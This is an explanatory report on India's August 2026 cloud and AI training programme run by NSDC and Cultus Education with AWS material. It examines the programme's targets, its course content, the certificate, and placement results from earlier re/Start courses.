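# India's cloud and AI training programme with Amazon Web Services, launched in August 2026

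## What was launched, and who does what

On 23 August 2026, India's National Skill Development Corporation (NSDC) and a training company, Cultus Education, launched a nationwide online programme that teaches cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, provides the course material, and India's Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship (the ministry) backs the programme. There are two tracks. On the foundational track, 150,000 learners (1.5 lakh in Indian sources) are to work through basic AWS lessons at their own pace. The intensive track offers 10,000 people AWS re/Start, a free course that prepares them for entry-level cloud jobs. Instructors teach it to groups, usually full-time for 12 weeks.

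Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A firm that wants to run a website or keep customer records can buy, house and maintain its own servers, or pay a provider such as AWS to use machines in the provider's data centres, usually by the hour or by the amount of data. The provider looks after the building and the hardware. The customer still has to choose and connect the machines, control who has access, monitor costs and deal with faults. Beginners in cloud jobs do the simpler parts of that work. Many firms also run their AI systems on rented machines, which is one reason cloud computing and AI are taught in the same course.

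The ministry mainly wants to reach young people in underserved communities and in Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities, which are loose labels for Indian cities smaller than the main metropolitan centres such as Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru. People usually put Indore and Coimbatore in Tier 2 and smaller places in Tier 3. But the programme covers every state and Union Territory (the regions that the central government runs directly), and the ministry announced no quota for smaller cities, so a graduate in Mumbai could presumably sign up too.

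### The four parties

Sources differ on who launched the programme. In the official title, on the Press Information Bureau's (2026) list of ministry releases, NSDC and Cultus launch the initiative "with Support from" AWS. Business Standard's *Skill ministry, Amazon launch nationwide cloud, AI skilling programme* (2026) credits the ministry and Amazon in its headline, although the article opens with NSDC and Cultus. Rediff's *NSDC And AWS Launch Major Cloud And AI Skilling Initiative* (2026) leaves Cultus out of the headline, and Prokerala's *Empowering tier 2, tier 3 youth with future skills* (2026) credits "the government". This matters a little for anyone who later wants to know whom to hold to the targets, because Cultus, rather than the better-known Amazon, has to deliver the teaching.

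NSDC, a public-private partnership under the ministry, has the job of promoting vocational training. It selected Cultus as the delivery partner. The fullest account of the ministry's release (TelecomTalk, 2026) does not cover how NSDC made that choice or what other firms it considered.

AWS contributes two existing resources, its library of digital lessons and re/Start. Partner organisations around the world normally recruit the re/Start students and hold the classes. AWS lists Cultus among these partners, along with Indian non-profits such as Don Bosco Tech Society and Magic Bus India Foundation. The list does not include joining dates, so it is unclear whether Cultus taught re/Start before the launch. Its entry mentions building a skilled and adaptable workforce but does not give the number of people trained or hired.

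Cultus is a young company. Paperli's *CULTUS EDUCATION AND TECHNOLOGY SERVICES PRIVATE LIMITED*, a commercial copy of the public company record last updated in August 2025, lists it as a private, unlisted firm incorporated on 13 August 2022, with a registered office in Bengaluru. Its paid-up capital, the money shareholders have put in for their shares, was 1 lakh rupees, or very roughly 1,000 US dollars. Small Indian companies often start with about that much, and the figure does not measure revenue, staff or experience, so it is not evidence of whether Cultus can do the job.

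The managing director is Nalin Kumar Singh, appointed in April 2024 according to the company record. The Org's *Nalin K. S*, a profile on an organisation-chart site and a weaker source, gives his start date as August 2022 and lists him as chief executive of Orbit Future Academy, an Indonesian training business, since October 2019. The AWS partner list also includes a training company called Orbit, which specialises in large programmes across several regions. This may be the same business, but the entry is too short to tell.

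### Three obstacles, and what the programme does about them

The ministry justifies the programme by saying that young people in smaller cities face three obstacles: little access to technical training that employers worldwide recognise, few connections to technology employers, and a lack of credentials to compete for cloud and AI jobs. *NSDC, Cultus Education partner with AWS to train 1.6 lakh youth* (Webindia123, 2026), a report from the news agency ANI, lists "limited local infrastructure" instead of limited training. People in small towns can learn from a good instructor through an online course, but they need a working computer and a steady connection, and the launch reports mention no help with either.

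All three obstacles the ministry names concern applicants rather than employers. If they are what keeps young people in smaller cities out of cloud jobs, removing them should put more of those people into work. But if the problem is that few firms want beginners, the training would mostly change who gets the jobs, not how many people have one. The ministry's statement does not address that possibility.

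Learners register online, then work through AWS's lessons on basic cloud and AI. The ministry says "participants demonstrating readiness" can go on to re/Start, but it did not define readiness. It could mean a test score, a set of finished lessons, an interview with Cultus, or being free during the day. ANI reports that learners complete the self-paced courses "before qualifying" for the taught groups, which suggests that finishing them is necessary but may not be enough.

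With 150,000 learners and 10,000 places, at most one learner in fifteen can move up, so this check will be very selective if demand is high. If Cultus picks the most able and determined learners, many of them would have found decent work without re/Start, and a high employment rate among graduates would partly reflect how they were selected.

AWS generally requires re/Start students to be 18 or older and either unemployed or underemployed, meaning that their work gives them too few hours or makes too little use of their skills. They must be free to attend the sessions and able to look for a new job afterwards, but they need no background in technology. AWS says requirements can differ by place and partner, and the ministry did not announce which ones Cultus will use. Under the general rules, a student halfway through a degree could take the first lessons but might well not get into re/Start.

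Students who are admitted get live classes with instructors, practical exercises and mentors, on subjects ranging from networking and security to programming and databases. TelecomTalk reports that graduates "will earn an AWS Certification". AWS promises less on its re/Start page, offering students free practice exams and free entry to the full exam. A student can finish the course and fail the exam, so either some graduates will have no certificate or Cultus will count only those who pass as graduates. The two counts would give quite different completion rates.

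Graduates then get "access to qualified interview opportunities" through connections with local employers, along with AWS's coaching on CVs and interviews. This is a promise of introductions, and the ministry named no employers who had agreed to interview graduates. The official statement, as Outlook Business also reported it, stresses that learners can train without moving to a metropolitan centre, which is possible because the classes are online. The ministry hopes they will find work without moving as well. For that, a graduate in a smaller city needs either a nearby firm with cloud work to offer or an employer elsewhere who will hire a beginner remotely.

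The programme is to end with a national hackathon, where participants build or present technical projects in front of hiring managers and industry leaders. It is unclear whether people who took only the foundational lessons may enter.

Everyone who registers gets some training from a well-known company, which addresses one of the three obstacles. Only re/Start offers the certificate and interviews that address the other two. About 140,000 of the 150,000 learners will therefore get only online lessons and possibly a hackathon.

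### What the partners said they wanted

Jayant Chaudhary, the minister of state who heads the ministry, linked the launch to Viksit Bharat, the government's goal of a developed India by 2047, in which a person's opportunities would not depend on geography or background. He spoke of young people in smaller towns getting the chance to learn skills for "the jobs of the future", but did not say how many jobs there would be or when they would come.

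Rani Burchmore, who leads AWS's skilling and social impact work in the Asia-Pacific region, said re/Start brings "net-new" talent into the workforce, to the benefit of individuals, employers and communities. "Net-new" implies people who would not otherwise have entered the field, and showing that would require comparing graduates with similar people who did not take the course. Burchmore also hoped that the new workforce would help organisations innovate faster "with the AWS Cloud". AWS would benefit too, because its products are easier to sell when more people know how to use them, and this holds to some extent whether or not a particular learner finds a job.

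Nalin Singh of Cultus came closest to proposing a test, saying that the true measure of skilling is whether learning turns into "confidence, credentials and meaningful career opportunities". Of these, only credentials are easy to count, and "career opportunities" could mean jobs or something much less.

### 150,000 or 160,000 people

Reports differ on the total number of learners. Business Standard gives 150,000 and says 10,000 "of these" will take re/Start. ANI's headline adds the two figures to make 1.6 lakh (160,000), and Organiser's *Scaling India’s AI Talent Pool* (2026) gives the same total. TelecomTalk's account of the release gives no total, saying only that 150,000 people get the foundational lessons "while" 10,000 get re/Start.

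The order of the stages suggests that the programme will train 150,000 people in total. If everyone starts with the foundational lessons and some move up to re/Start, the 150,000 already includes the 10,000 re/Start students. ANI's own text describes this order, which casts doubt on the 160,000 in its headline. That figure is right as a count of training places, but it would be right as a count of people only if all 10,000 re/Start students entered directly, without taking the foundational lessons. A few might, since AWS directs re/Start applicants to its partners' own application sites, but nothing in the announcement suggests that this is the plan.

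The extra 10,000 matters little, because either total is less than 0.2% of the 87 million young Indians who are not studying, working or in training. That figure comes from the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Business Standard ran it in a headline around the time of the launch. The difference between the two tracks is far more important. The programme plans to prepare 10,000 people for jobs, but a reader who sees "150,000" next to "job-ready" could easily think it plans to prepare all 150,000.

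### What the partners have not disclosed

Neither TelecomTalk's account of the release nor the agency reports that Webindia123 and Prokerala carried include a budget. Learners don't pay for re/Start, so the money for instructors and mentors could come from the ministry, NSDC, AWS, outside donors or some mix of them. The terms of payment matter as well as the amount. A training company paid for each enrolment has reason to fill seats, but if it earns part of its fee only when a trainee starts work, it has reason to choose trainees carefully and press employers to hire them.

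There is no timetable either, so it is hard to judge how ambitious the plan is for Cultus, a four-year-old company. The ministry gave no group size, but if trainees were taught in groups of 30, for example, 10,000 of them would make about 333 groups. If each group takes 12 weeks and Cultus fits in four rounds a year, it would need to run about 83 groups at once to finish within one year, but only about 28 to finish within three.

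The most serious gap is the lack of a job target. The partners announced how many people they mean to teach, but not what number or share should be in work afterwards, what sort of work, or how soon. If all 10,000 re/Start students took the course and none found a job, the programme would still have met every figure in the announcement. The partners also did not commit to publishing how many learners finish, pass the exam or get hired, and they did not name anyone independent to check.

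The Press Information Bureau lists fifteen further releases from the ministry between the launch and 9 October 2026. None is about this programme, and none announces enrolment, a first re/Start group or a date for the hackathon. This does not mean the programme is delayed, since even a group that began its 12 weeks on the day of the launch would have been in class until the middle of November.

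## What the courses teach and what the certificate shows

The partners have not published a syllabus for either track. The content of re/Start is still fairly easy to establish, because other organisations have taught the course in India for years and describe it in some detail. The content of the foundational track is harder to establish.

### The foundational lessons

The ministry promises "AWS digital training content" on basic cloud and AI concepts in its release, which TelecomTalk quotes at length. The release does not name the lessons, give their length or language, or mention a test. AWS's online learning centre, Skill Builder, has recorded courses, practice labs and a learning game called Cloud Quest, all of which AWS recommends to people preparing for its entry-level exam. Cultus could turn this material into a two-hour introduction or several weeks of study.

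Lessons at this level usually explain what a firm rents when it uses the cloud, how the provider charges for it and who is responsible for security. That may be enough for an office worker to follow a conversation with the IT department, or for a student to find out whether the subject interests them, but it is not enough to repair a server. Without a test, the partners could count someone as trained who had only played the videos.

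Some of this material was already free. Amazon's *Free AWS training courses* lists machine learning courses that anyone can take after creating a free account. For a young person with a computer and an internet connection, the new track probably adds few lessons, but it can still provide a reason to begin and a route into re/Start.

### What re/Start teaches, in one task

Generation India, a non-profit that has taught re/Start online to graduates of India's less prestigious colleges, lists eight modules: cloud basics, Linux, networking, security, Python, databases, AWS services and web servers. The ministry's list is shorter but adds "AI fundamentals". An ordinary job can use all of these subjects except AI. For example, a trainee might have to put a website on AWS that takes orders for a tailor in Indore.

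The trainee begins by renting a server from EC2, AWS's service for virtual machines, which are slices of a physical computer that behave like separate computers. The server will probably run Linux, a free operating system common on web servers. It has no screen or mouse, so the trainee controls it from a laptop by typing commands to install the program that sends pages to visitors, copy the site's files into the right folder, and start the program. The Linux module covers this kind of work, along with reading the server's error logs.

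The trainee also sets up networking so that visitors can find the server. This involves placing the machine in a VPC, a private section of AWS's network, and opening a path from there to the internet. The trainee then uses Route 53, AWS's domain name service, to link the tailor's web address to the server's numerical one.

Next, the trainee sets the firewall to accept web traffic from anyone but logins only from the tailor's own connection. Internet traffic arrives at numbered "ports", normally 80 and 443 for web pages and 22 for remote logins to Linux. Beginners often leave the login port open to the whole world, and attackers run programs that search for this mistake. The orders, with customers' names and phone numbers, go into a database on RDS, AWS's database service. Another firewall rule lets only the web server reach the database.

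Last, the trainee sets up a backup by writing a short Python script that packs the website's files into one archive, adds the date to its name and copies it to S3, AWS's file storage. A Linux scheduling tool runs the script at 2 a.m. every day. The script needs permission to write to S3, which the trainee grants through IAM, AWS's system for managing permissions. A careful trainee allows the server only to add files to that one storage area. If the trainee also sets S3 to keep old versions, an intruder who takes over the server still can't destroy the earlier backups. RDS can back up the database. The trainee should then restore one copy to check that the backup works.

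All of these services appear in the outline of a similar course, *Participants in our Yes 2 Tech Learn and Earn Program*. The harder part of the job is working out why the site has stopped loading. The disk may be full, the web program may have crashed, someone may have changed a firewall rule, or the tailor may have forgotten to renew the domain name. Finding the cause draws on every module and is close to what a junior support technician does all day.

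### Twelve weeks of full days

SoStakes' *Impact Assessment Report* gives the best breakdown of the course. It evaluates re/Start classes that Magic Bus India Foundation held in Chennai, Pune and Bengaluru with money from the charitable arm of the IT company Mphasis. Trainees spent five weeks on cloud basics, Linux, networking, security and Python, then three and a half weeks on AWS itself, then two weeks on communication, CVs and interviews. SoStakes does not account for the other week and a half of the twelve-week course, which may have gone on orientation, revision and the exam.

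Five subjects in five weeks leaves about a week for each, which is enough to write the tailor's backup script with some help but not nearly enough to become a programmer. SoStakes recommended a longer technical part that goes beyond the introductory material, and more practice in communication and interviews. Cultus could hardly fit both into the same twelve weeks.

Magic Bus India Foundation's *AWS re/Start programme* requires six to eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, or 360 to 480 hours in all. *AWS re/Start Program*, from the Tata group's job-training organisation Tata STRIVE, requires trainees to be free from 9 am to 5:30 pm, Monday to Saturday, and to have their own computer and a steady internet connection. The London version at WAES, an adult education college, adds evening coursework to a nine-to-five day. Although tuition is free, a trainee who has to earn money during those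 three months will struggle to keep up.

The ministry gave neither dates nor hours, so it is unclear whether the new programme keeps this schedule. Amazon still described re/Start as a 12-week course in September 2026, but AWS allows two to three months and lets each partner set the dates. *AWS re/Start Training*, from the American non-profit Per Scholas, advertises an even longer course, with 15 weeks of live online classes from October 2026. Cultus could therefore lengthen the course and teach it on evenings and weekends, which would suit people with jobs, or shorten it to train 10,000 people sooner. Any comparison of its results with those of earlier courses would need to account for differences in hours.

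Online students also need suitable equipment. Per Scholas requires a fairly recent laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and a connection of at least 20 megabits per second. Cultus may accept less, because the rented servers do most of the computing, but taking live video classes and doing labs on a phone would be very difficult.

The earlier Indian courses also had stricter entry requirements than AWS itself sets. Magic Bus and Generation India limited re/Start to people aged 21 to 25 with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and Generation India tested applicants' arithmetic, logic and English before interviewing them. A pace that suits an engineering graduate may be too fast for someone who left education after school, and the ministry has not said which group Cultus will mostly teach.

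### Which certificate, and what the exam tests

Neither the ministry nor AWS's current course page specifies which certificate graduates are to earn. It is very likely the AWS Certified Cloud Practitioner, the company's entry-level certificate. Magic Bus prepared its trainees for that exam and gave them a voucher for it, and Per Scholas still lists it for the class starting in October 2026. The next level, "Associate", would be a strange choice for beginners because AWS designs those certificates for people who already perform a specific technical role. The programme might also include a separate beginners' certificate in AI.

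Trainees also get a digital badge for finishing re/Start, which is separate from the certificate.

The exam lasts 90 minutes and has 65 questions, each with one or more correct answers to pick from a list. Fifty questions count towards the score, and AWS uses the other 15 to try out material for later exams. According to AWS's guide to the current version, cloud technology and services make up 34% of the score, security and compliance 30%, general cloud concepts 24%, and billing, pricing and support 12%. The pass mark is 700 out of 1,000, according to Salesforce's *Learn About the AWS Certified Cloud Practitioner Exam*. The certificate is valid for three years.

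The exam fee is 100 US dollars. Re/Start students normally pay nothing, but the ministry did not promise the same to people who take only the foundational lessons. Magic Bus admits trainees from families earning less than 3 lakh rupees a year, or 25,000 a month. For a family at that limit, the fee is more than a third of a month's income. Language is also a barrier, because AWS offers the exam in English and about a dozen other languages and variants, none of them Indian.

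AWS says the exam is for people in sales, marketing and project management who need a general understanding of the cloud, and for newcomers switching to a cloud career. AWS's exam guide lists coding, designing systems, troubleshooting and implementation as out of scope.

For the tailor's website, a candidate might have to know that the backup files go in S3, or that AWS secures the building and the hardware while the customer has to keep the server's Linux up to date. The exam would not ask the candidate to write the script, set the firewall or work out why the site was down, which is the work the tailor would be paying for.

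The certificate shows less than the course teaches. A re/Start graduate with 400 hours of labs and a salesperson who studied in the evenings can both hold it, and an employer who looks only at the certificate cannot tell them apart. This is a reason to give trainees some record of what they have built, and the planned hackathon might help a little with that. The exam is still a hurdle, as 40% of the trainees in the Mphasis-funded course finished without the certificate, but this does not show whether the certificate helps anyone get hired.

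### How much AI, and for which jobs

The programme's announcement gives AI much more prominence than the course outlines do. None of Generation India's eight modules is on AI, and the curriculum that SoStakes describes has no AI module either. Newer versions of the course have added some AI content. Amazon says re/Start now covers "artificial intelligence and machine learning concepts", and Per Scholas includes an introduction to AI services on AWS.

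The Cloud Practitioner exam requires little more than recognising AWS's AI products. *Identify AWS Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Services And Analytics Services*, a study guide on the programmers' site DEV Community, says candidates should know what a few products are for, such as SageMaker, which specialists use to build and train AI models. This material is part of one task in one of the exam's four subjects. Training Camp's *What's changing with AWS certifications in 2026 and what to take instead* reports that AWS has since added generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to the exam guide. The change is plausible but unconfirmed, because Training Camp sells exam courses and AWS's own index of exams does not mention it.

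Even the separate AI Practitioner exam doesn't cover building models, according to AWS's guide. AWS (2026) recommends that candidates for the machine learning engineering certificate have at least a year's experience with its AI tools and another year in a related job. Re/Start could fairly be described as a cloud support course with an introduction to AI. A graduate will probably be able to explain what a language model is and perhaps connect a website to a ready-made AI service.

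The published outlines of the Indian courses do not mention AI-assisted programming, a skill that may matter more than model-building. In the same announcement, AWS calls it "a core competency, not an optional add-on" for developers, and it is rewriting its developer exam to match. An AI assistant can write the tailor's backup script in seconds, but the trainee must then notice that the script has permission to delete everything. Cultus could easily add this way of working to the courses.

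Magic Bus gives the most realistic list of jobs. Its graduates should be ready to install equipment, carry out configurations that others have designed, work in a data centre, handle the first round of support requests, and automate simple tasks in Python. Generation India reports that its graduates resolve support tickets and assist a senior engineer until they gain further certificates. It also lists software developers among its graduates, but it recruited people with technical degrees, who may already have known how to program.

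AWS aims higher, at "entry to mid-level" roles up to infrastructure engineer. Per Scholas tells applicants with less than two years' experience that their first job will generally be in entry-level technical support, and that remote jobs at this level "are difficult to obtain". Per Scholas is describing the United States, and Indian employers may be more flexible. But if such jobs are also hard to get in India, fewer young people will be able to train and find work without moving to a big city, as the ministry hopes.

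### Training on one supplier's product

The obvious objection is that AWS is using a public programme to train people on its own product. It has a large interest in doing so. AWS said in May 2023 that it planned to invest 12.7 billion US dollars in cloud infrastructure in India by 2030, and in December 2025 Amazon announced more than 35 billion by 2030 for all its Indian businesses, including online shopping. AWS needs customers for data centres on that scale, and it loses or has to wait for sales when firms can't hire staff to set up cloud services. In Amazon's *AWS re/Start India prepares local talent for cloud careers* (2021), Amit Mehta, then head of AWS training in India, said that organisations were struggling to hire the people they needed for this work.

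AWS's competitors are doing much the same. *Oracle’s Massive Skill Drive* (Patel, 2026) reports that Oracle and the state of Uttar Pradesh plan to train 300,000 people in AI, cloud computing and data science by 2029. The skill ministry is also working with Google Cloud on a pilot at a university in Meerut, according to *AI goes to class as MSDE, Google Cloud pilot smart skills framework*. The ministry is therefore not tied to AWS, although learners in the new programme will see mainly AWS tools.

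The focus on AWS probably limits learners less than it seems. In the course that SoStakes describes, five of the eight and a half technical weeks went on fundamentals. Linux, Python and the basic rules of networking work the same way on any supplier's machines. Much of the AWS material also has close equivalents elsewhere. For example, a graduate who can rent a server on AWS's EC2 can do much the same on Microsoft's Azure Virtual Machines. Permissions and prices differ more and take longer to relearn. AWS is also a sensible place to start. According to SoStakes, AWS, Microsoft and Google together took 65% of the world's cloud spending in 2023, and AWS was the largest of the three. But firms in Indore or Coimbatore may not follow the global pattern.

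The certificate is less transferable than the training. Nearly everything in the exam concerns AWS's own services, terms and prices, so a graduate applying to a firm that uses Microsoft would have to explain why the certificate is relevant. The objection has some merit here, because the ministry says the lack of recognised credentials is one of the obstacles it wants to remove.

Ten days after the launch, IIT Madras Pravartak and SWAYAM Plus introduced an alternative, a 100-hour programme on several suppliers' clouds. Pravartak is a technology foundation linked to the engineering institute IIT Madras, and SWAYAM Plus is the education ministry's platform for job-oriented online courses. According to India Education Diary's *IIT Madras Pravartak and SWAYAM Plus launch Multi-Cloud Programme* (2026), the programme includes hands-on work and covers both AWS and Microsoft Azure. This lets learners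 see which ideas carry over from one supplier to another.

They get much less time to practise, though. A hundred hours is between a fifth and just over a quarter of what Magic Bus asks for, and the teachers divide it among several suppliers. The broader course looks like the better use of time for someone who already works in IT. A beginner who has never used Linux probably gains more from setting up and repairing many small systems on one cloud, and could take a short course on a second supplier afterwards.

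## Results reported by earlier AWS re/Start courses

Several organisations that teach re/Start have reported the share of their trainees who found jobs, which ranges from about a third to 85%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between countries and courses, but much of it probably comes from differences in what each organisation counts as a job.

### The worldwide totals

Amazon says more than 30,000 people have found technology jobs after finishing re/Start since 2017, a figure based on reports from its partners. Amazon first published the page giving this total in June 2025 and raised the total by 10,000 in September 2026. The first 20,000 jobs therefore took about eight years, and the next 10,000 took about sixteen months. The course may be growing fast, but late reports from partners could also explain the increase.

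Amazon does not say how many people took the course, so the total cannot be converted into a success rate. For example, 30,000 jobs would be an excellent result if 35,000 people had trained, but a weak one if 84,000 had.

The total is also a poor measure for judging the Indian programme, because it counts jobs and the programme's figure of 10,000 counts re/Start training places. Cultus would have to find work for every trainee to match the 10,000 jobs that Amazon added in September 2026. If it found work for 36% of its trainees, as one Indian course did, it would add 3,600 jobs to the worldwide total, an increase of 12% rather than a third.

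Teaching that many people is more realistic. Escola da Nuvem, a Brazilian non-profit, put 3,119 people through re/Start in 2024, according to the Brazilian software association ABES. At that pace, Cultus would need a little over three years.

AWS and its partners also used to advertise the percentage of graduates whom re/Start "connects" with job opportunities, which is different from the percentage who got jobs. A 2022 press release in India Education Diary, *Generation India celebrates the graduation of AWS re/Start learners*, put the figure at more than 90%. In April 2023, *AWS and Tech Mahindra Foundation Celebrate Helping Local Learners Secure Tech Roles*, also in India Education Diary, gave a figure of more than 98%, but for "job interview opportunities".

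Connecting someone can mean little. According to Amazon, once learners at the American partner Per Scholas are ready, staff introduce them to possible openings among the employers they know. If a partner told 100 graduates about a single vacancy for a support technician, it would have connected all 100, even if the employer interviewed five and hired one. A 98% connection rate is therefore compatible with almost any share of graduates finding jobs, and so is the new programme's promise of interviews.

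### The Magic Bus course in three Indian cities

The most detailed Indian results come from the Magic Bus classes that Mphasis's foundation funded. Magic Bus recruited at colleges near its centres, among people who had graduated that year or in the previous three and whose households had incomes below 10,000 rupees a month. Applicants had to pass a test and an interview. Magic Bus selected 867 people, of whom 40 dropped out.

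Of the 827 who finished, 497 (60%) passed the AWS exam and 295 (36%) had been placed in jobs by mid-January 2024, according to SoStakes. Training had ended by July 2023, so the last trainees had had about six months to find work and the earliest about a year. Magic Bus planned to keep looking for employers until March 2024, so the final number of placements may have been somewhat higher.

The jobs paid 19,150 rupees a month on average, against a target of 15,000. For a family living on less than 10,000, that is a very large increase. But the average leaves out everyone without a job, and 38% of those who got one earned less than the target. Only 182 people, or 22% of those who finished, got a job that paid at least 15,000 rupees.

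Magic Bus blamed the low placements on slow hiring by IT companies, and SoStakes thought this could well be the reason. The explanation may be right, but SoStakes offers no hiring figures to support it, and the job market for beginners may have changed since. SoStakes also thought that contact with more employers could get at least 70% into work, so it evidently didn't think the market was the only cause.

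Results differed a lot between the cities. The table uses SoStakes's counts, with the numbers for uncertified trainees worked out by subtraction.

| City | Finished | Passed the exam | Placed | Placed, with certificate | Placed, without certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chennai | 199 | 180 (90%) | 91 (46%) | 87 of 180 (48%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Pune | 217 | 144 (66%) | 61 (28%) | 58 of 144 (40%) | 3 of 73 (4%) |
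| Bengaluru | 411 | 173 (42%) | 143 (35%) | 89 of 173 (51%) | 54 of 238 (23%) |
| All | 827 | 497 (60%) | 295 (36%) | 234 of 497 (47%) | 61 of 330 (18%) |

Bengaluru had by far the lowest pass rate. One of its two centres lost time over a change of teachers, and Magic Bus put 50 to 75 people in some groups, instead of the usual 20 to 40, to keep to the timetable. SoStakes did not test whether the crowding caused the failures, and Bengaluru's trainees may also have differed from those elsewhere. But Cultus has more than ten times as many people to teach, and it will also be tempted to enlarge its groups if it falls behind.

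Bengaluru's placements also depended heavily on one employer. Career Labs Technologies, a training company and approved NSDC partner, hired 99 of the 143. SoStakes lists it among the firms that paid more than 20,000 rupees, so these were not bad jobs by the standards of the course, but it does not describe the work. Without Career Labs, placement would have been 11% in Bengaluru and 24% overall, assuming that none of the 99 had found other jobs. Those 99 hires added about 12 percentage points to the overall placement rate for a course of 827 people, but would add only about one in a programme of 10,000.

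About 80 employers hired someone, which SoStakes sees as a sign of wide interest. But 13 of them accounted for two thirds of the placements, and the rest hired one or two people each on average. Finding several thousand jobs that way would mean approaching many firms.

### Whether the certificate made the difference

Among trainees with the certificate, 47% had a job, compared with 18% of those without it. SoStakes concludes that this "underscores the importance of the AWS certification". The gap appears in all three cities, so it is not just a result of Chennai having both more certificates and more jobs, but this doesn't prove that the certificate got people hired.

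The two groups probably differed before anyone sat the exam. A trainee who reads English easily, studies in the evenings and is comfortable with computers will tend to pass the exam and do well in an interview, so some gap would have remained even if AWS had cancelled the exam. Magic Bus might also have recommended its certified trainees to employers first, in which case the certificate did not necessarily matter to the employers themselves.

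Only 44 people in Bengaluru found jobs outside Career Labs, so at least ten of the uncertified trainees there must have taken jobs at Career Labs. This means at least one large employer did not require the certificate.

In SoStakes's survey of 222 trainees, 78% felt that the certificate helped in getting a job, but 54% had not got a job through Magic Bus. Unless many of that 54% had found work on their own, some trainees who felt the certificate helped had not got a job and were only hoping it would help.

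A better test would compare trainees who scored just above and just below the pass mark of 700. Someone with 705 is hardly more able than someone with 695, so a large difference in their employment rates would suggest that the certificate itself helps people get jobs. With 10,000 trainees, there should be enough people near the pass mark for this comparison, provided Cultus and AWS keep the scores and job records.

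### How far to trust the SoStakes figures

Some of SoStakes's figures are inconsistent, though not enough to change the overall findings. It gives the certified share as 92% in Chennai, 69% in Pune and 49% in Bengaluru in one place, and as 90%, 66% and 42% in another. Only the lower set matches its counts. The higher set would fit if it excluded about 70 trainees who never took the exam, but this is a guess. SoStakes also gives Bengaluru's placements as both 143 and 141, and the number of people selected as both 867 and 887.

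SoStakes says in its disclaimer that it did not independently verify the data it used from Magic Bus and other partners, and that its work was not an audit. It does not report checking payslips or calling employers to confirm that the 295 were at work. Mphasis's foundation, which paid for the course, was also the client for the assessment.

A consultant who wanted to please the client would have reported a placement rate higher than 36%, and Magic Bus had no obvious reason to understate its placements. The rate could still understate employment, because Magic Bus may not have heard about jobs that trainees found for themselves.

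### Other Indian partners

Don Bosco Tech Society, another non-profit, reported a better result in October 2024. It had trained 1,500 people through re/Start in two years and placed "over 50%" of graduates, at an average salary of 28,000, presumably in rupees a month (Don Bosco Tech Society, 2024). It said it did this despite employers' preference for experienced people. The two courses overlapped in time, which casts some doubt on the idea that a weak job market alone explains Magic Bus's weaker result.

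The two rates may be closer than they look. Don Bosco counts internships as well as full-time jobs, and an internship can end after a few months. It also describes all 1,500 as certified. If that means they had all passed the exam, the fair comparison is with Magic Bus's certified trainees, 47% of whom had jobs.

Many of Don Bosco's trainees also had classroom teaching. Accenture paid for in-person re/Start classes at Don Bosco, Magic Bus and two other non-profits, according to Amazon's *Accenture and AWS collaborate to upskill youth in India for cloud careers* (2022). The first groups met in 11 cities, including smaller ones such as Kurnool and Punalur. Don Bosco says it recruits in Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities for jobs "in metro areas", so its graduates often have to move, which the ministry hopes the new programme will make unnecessary.

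The IT company Capgemini reports many more jobs than Magic Bus or Don Bosco, but its figures cover much more than cloud training. According to AWS, Capgemini agreed to fund 1,800 re/Start learners between 2021 and 2024 and hired some of them. It has not published a job rate for those learners. Capgemini's *Digital Academy* (2025) covers a wider programme with the training company EduBridge, which offered an AWS Cloud Practitioner course alongside courses in Java and financial sales. Of the 6,019 people who enrolled, 4,933 completed their training and 4,005 got jobs, or 81% of those who finished and 67% of those who enrolled.

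Cloud trainees may have done better or worse than that average. Only 4% of participants listed cloud skills among what they had gained, and 21% said their training did not match their job at all. Capgemini's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that 4,005 trainees had jobs, but its numbers for those who joined Capgemini and those who joined other firms add up to all 4,933 trainees.

Generation India's *India Impact Report* also lacks a separate placement rate for re/Start. Its rates of 77% within three months and 83% within six cover all Generation India's courses, from nursing assistance to retail, and only 9% of learners were in technology. There is no separate re/Start rate for Project AMBER, the ministry's earlier job-training project, either, although Generation's *Project AMBER Report* (2024) profiles two re/Start graduates earning 8.7 and 11 lakh rupees a year. Those salaries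 are roughly four and five times the Magic Bus average, but a publicity report would naturally feature the best cases.

### Online re/Start in the Philippines

Edukasyon.ph, a Philippine education company, teaches re/Start entirely online, as Cultus plans to. Its course runs full-time on weekdays for 12 weeks. It had 1,091 graduates by January 2026, according to its AWS re/Start page. Of these, 42% had passed the exam within three months of graduating and 85% had jobs within six months.

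Of 50 graduates whose places the oil company Chevron had paid for, 31 (62%) found work within three months, according to Context.ph's *AWS re/Start program helps Filipinos launch tech careers* (2025). This makes the 85% figure easier to believe, since the rate could plausibly rise from 62% at three months to 85% at six, but 50 graduates is a small sample.

It is less clear who the 85% includes, because Edukasyon.ph does not define "employed" and Context.ph mentions jobs in multinationals, government agencies and start-ups without describing the work. The figure might include graduates who took call centre jobs, or underemployed people who kept the jobs they had at the start, since re/Start is open to underemployed people. Edukasyon.ph also does not report how many people began the course, how many graduates it reached, or whether it counted recent graduates who had not yet had six months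 to look for work.

The certificate seems to have mattered less in the Philippines than in India. At least half of the graduates with jobs had not passed the exam within three months, even assuming every certified graduate was employed. In the Magic Bus course in India, 79% of those with jobs were certified. Philippine employers may care less about the certificate, or more of the jobs may have been unrelated to cloud computing.

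The way a partner selects and teaches its trainees may affect pass rates at least as much as whether it teaches online or in a classroom. Pass rates varied more between Chennai and Bengaluru than between India as a whole and the Philippines. The lower Philippine rate of 42% is the same as that of Magic Bus's classrooms in Bengaluru, and Escola da Nuvem's figures for 2024 also work out at 42%. However, SoStakes reports a view that Magic Bus's online teaching during the pandemic worked less well than the classroom.

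### What these rates would mean for 10,000 trainees

If 10,000 people finished the new programme's intensive track and did as well as the Magic Bus trainees, about 6,000 would pass the exam and 3,600 would be placed. At Edukasyon.ph's rates, 4,200 would pass and 8,500 would have jobs. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they assume that nobody drops out. Nearly a fifth of the people who enrolled in Capgemini's academy dropped out.

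The two partners probably measured employment differently, which may explain why Edukasyon.ph reported fewer certificates than Magic Bus but more than twice as many jobs. SoStakes counted placements by a fixed date, apparently those that Magic Bus had arranged or knew about. Edukasyon.ph counted people in work within six months, with no stated limit on the kind of work or how they found it. Most Magic Bus trainees had longer than six months, so the time allowed does not explain the gap.

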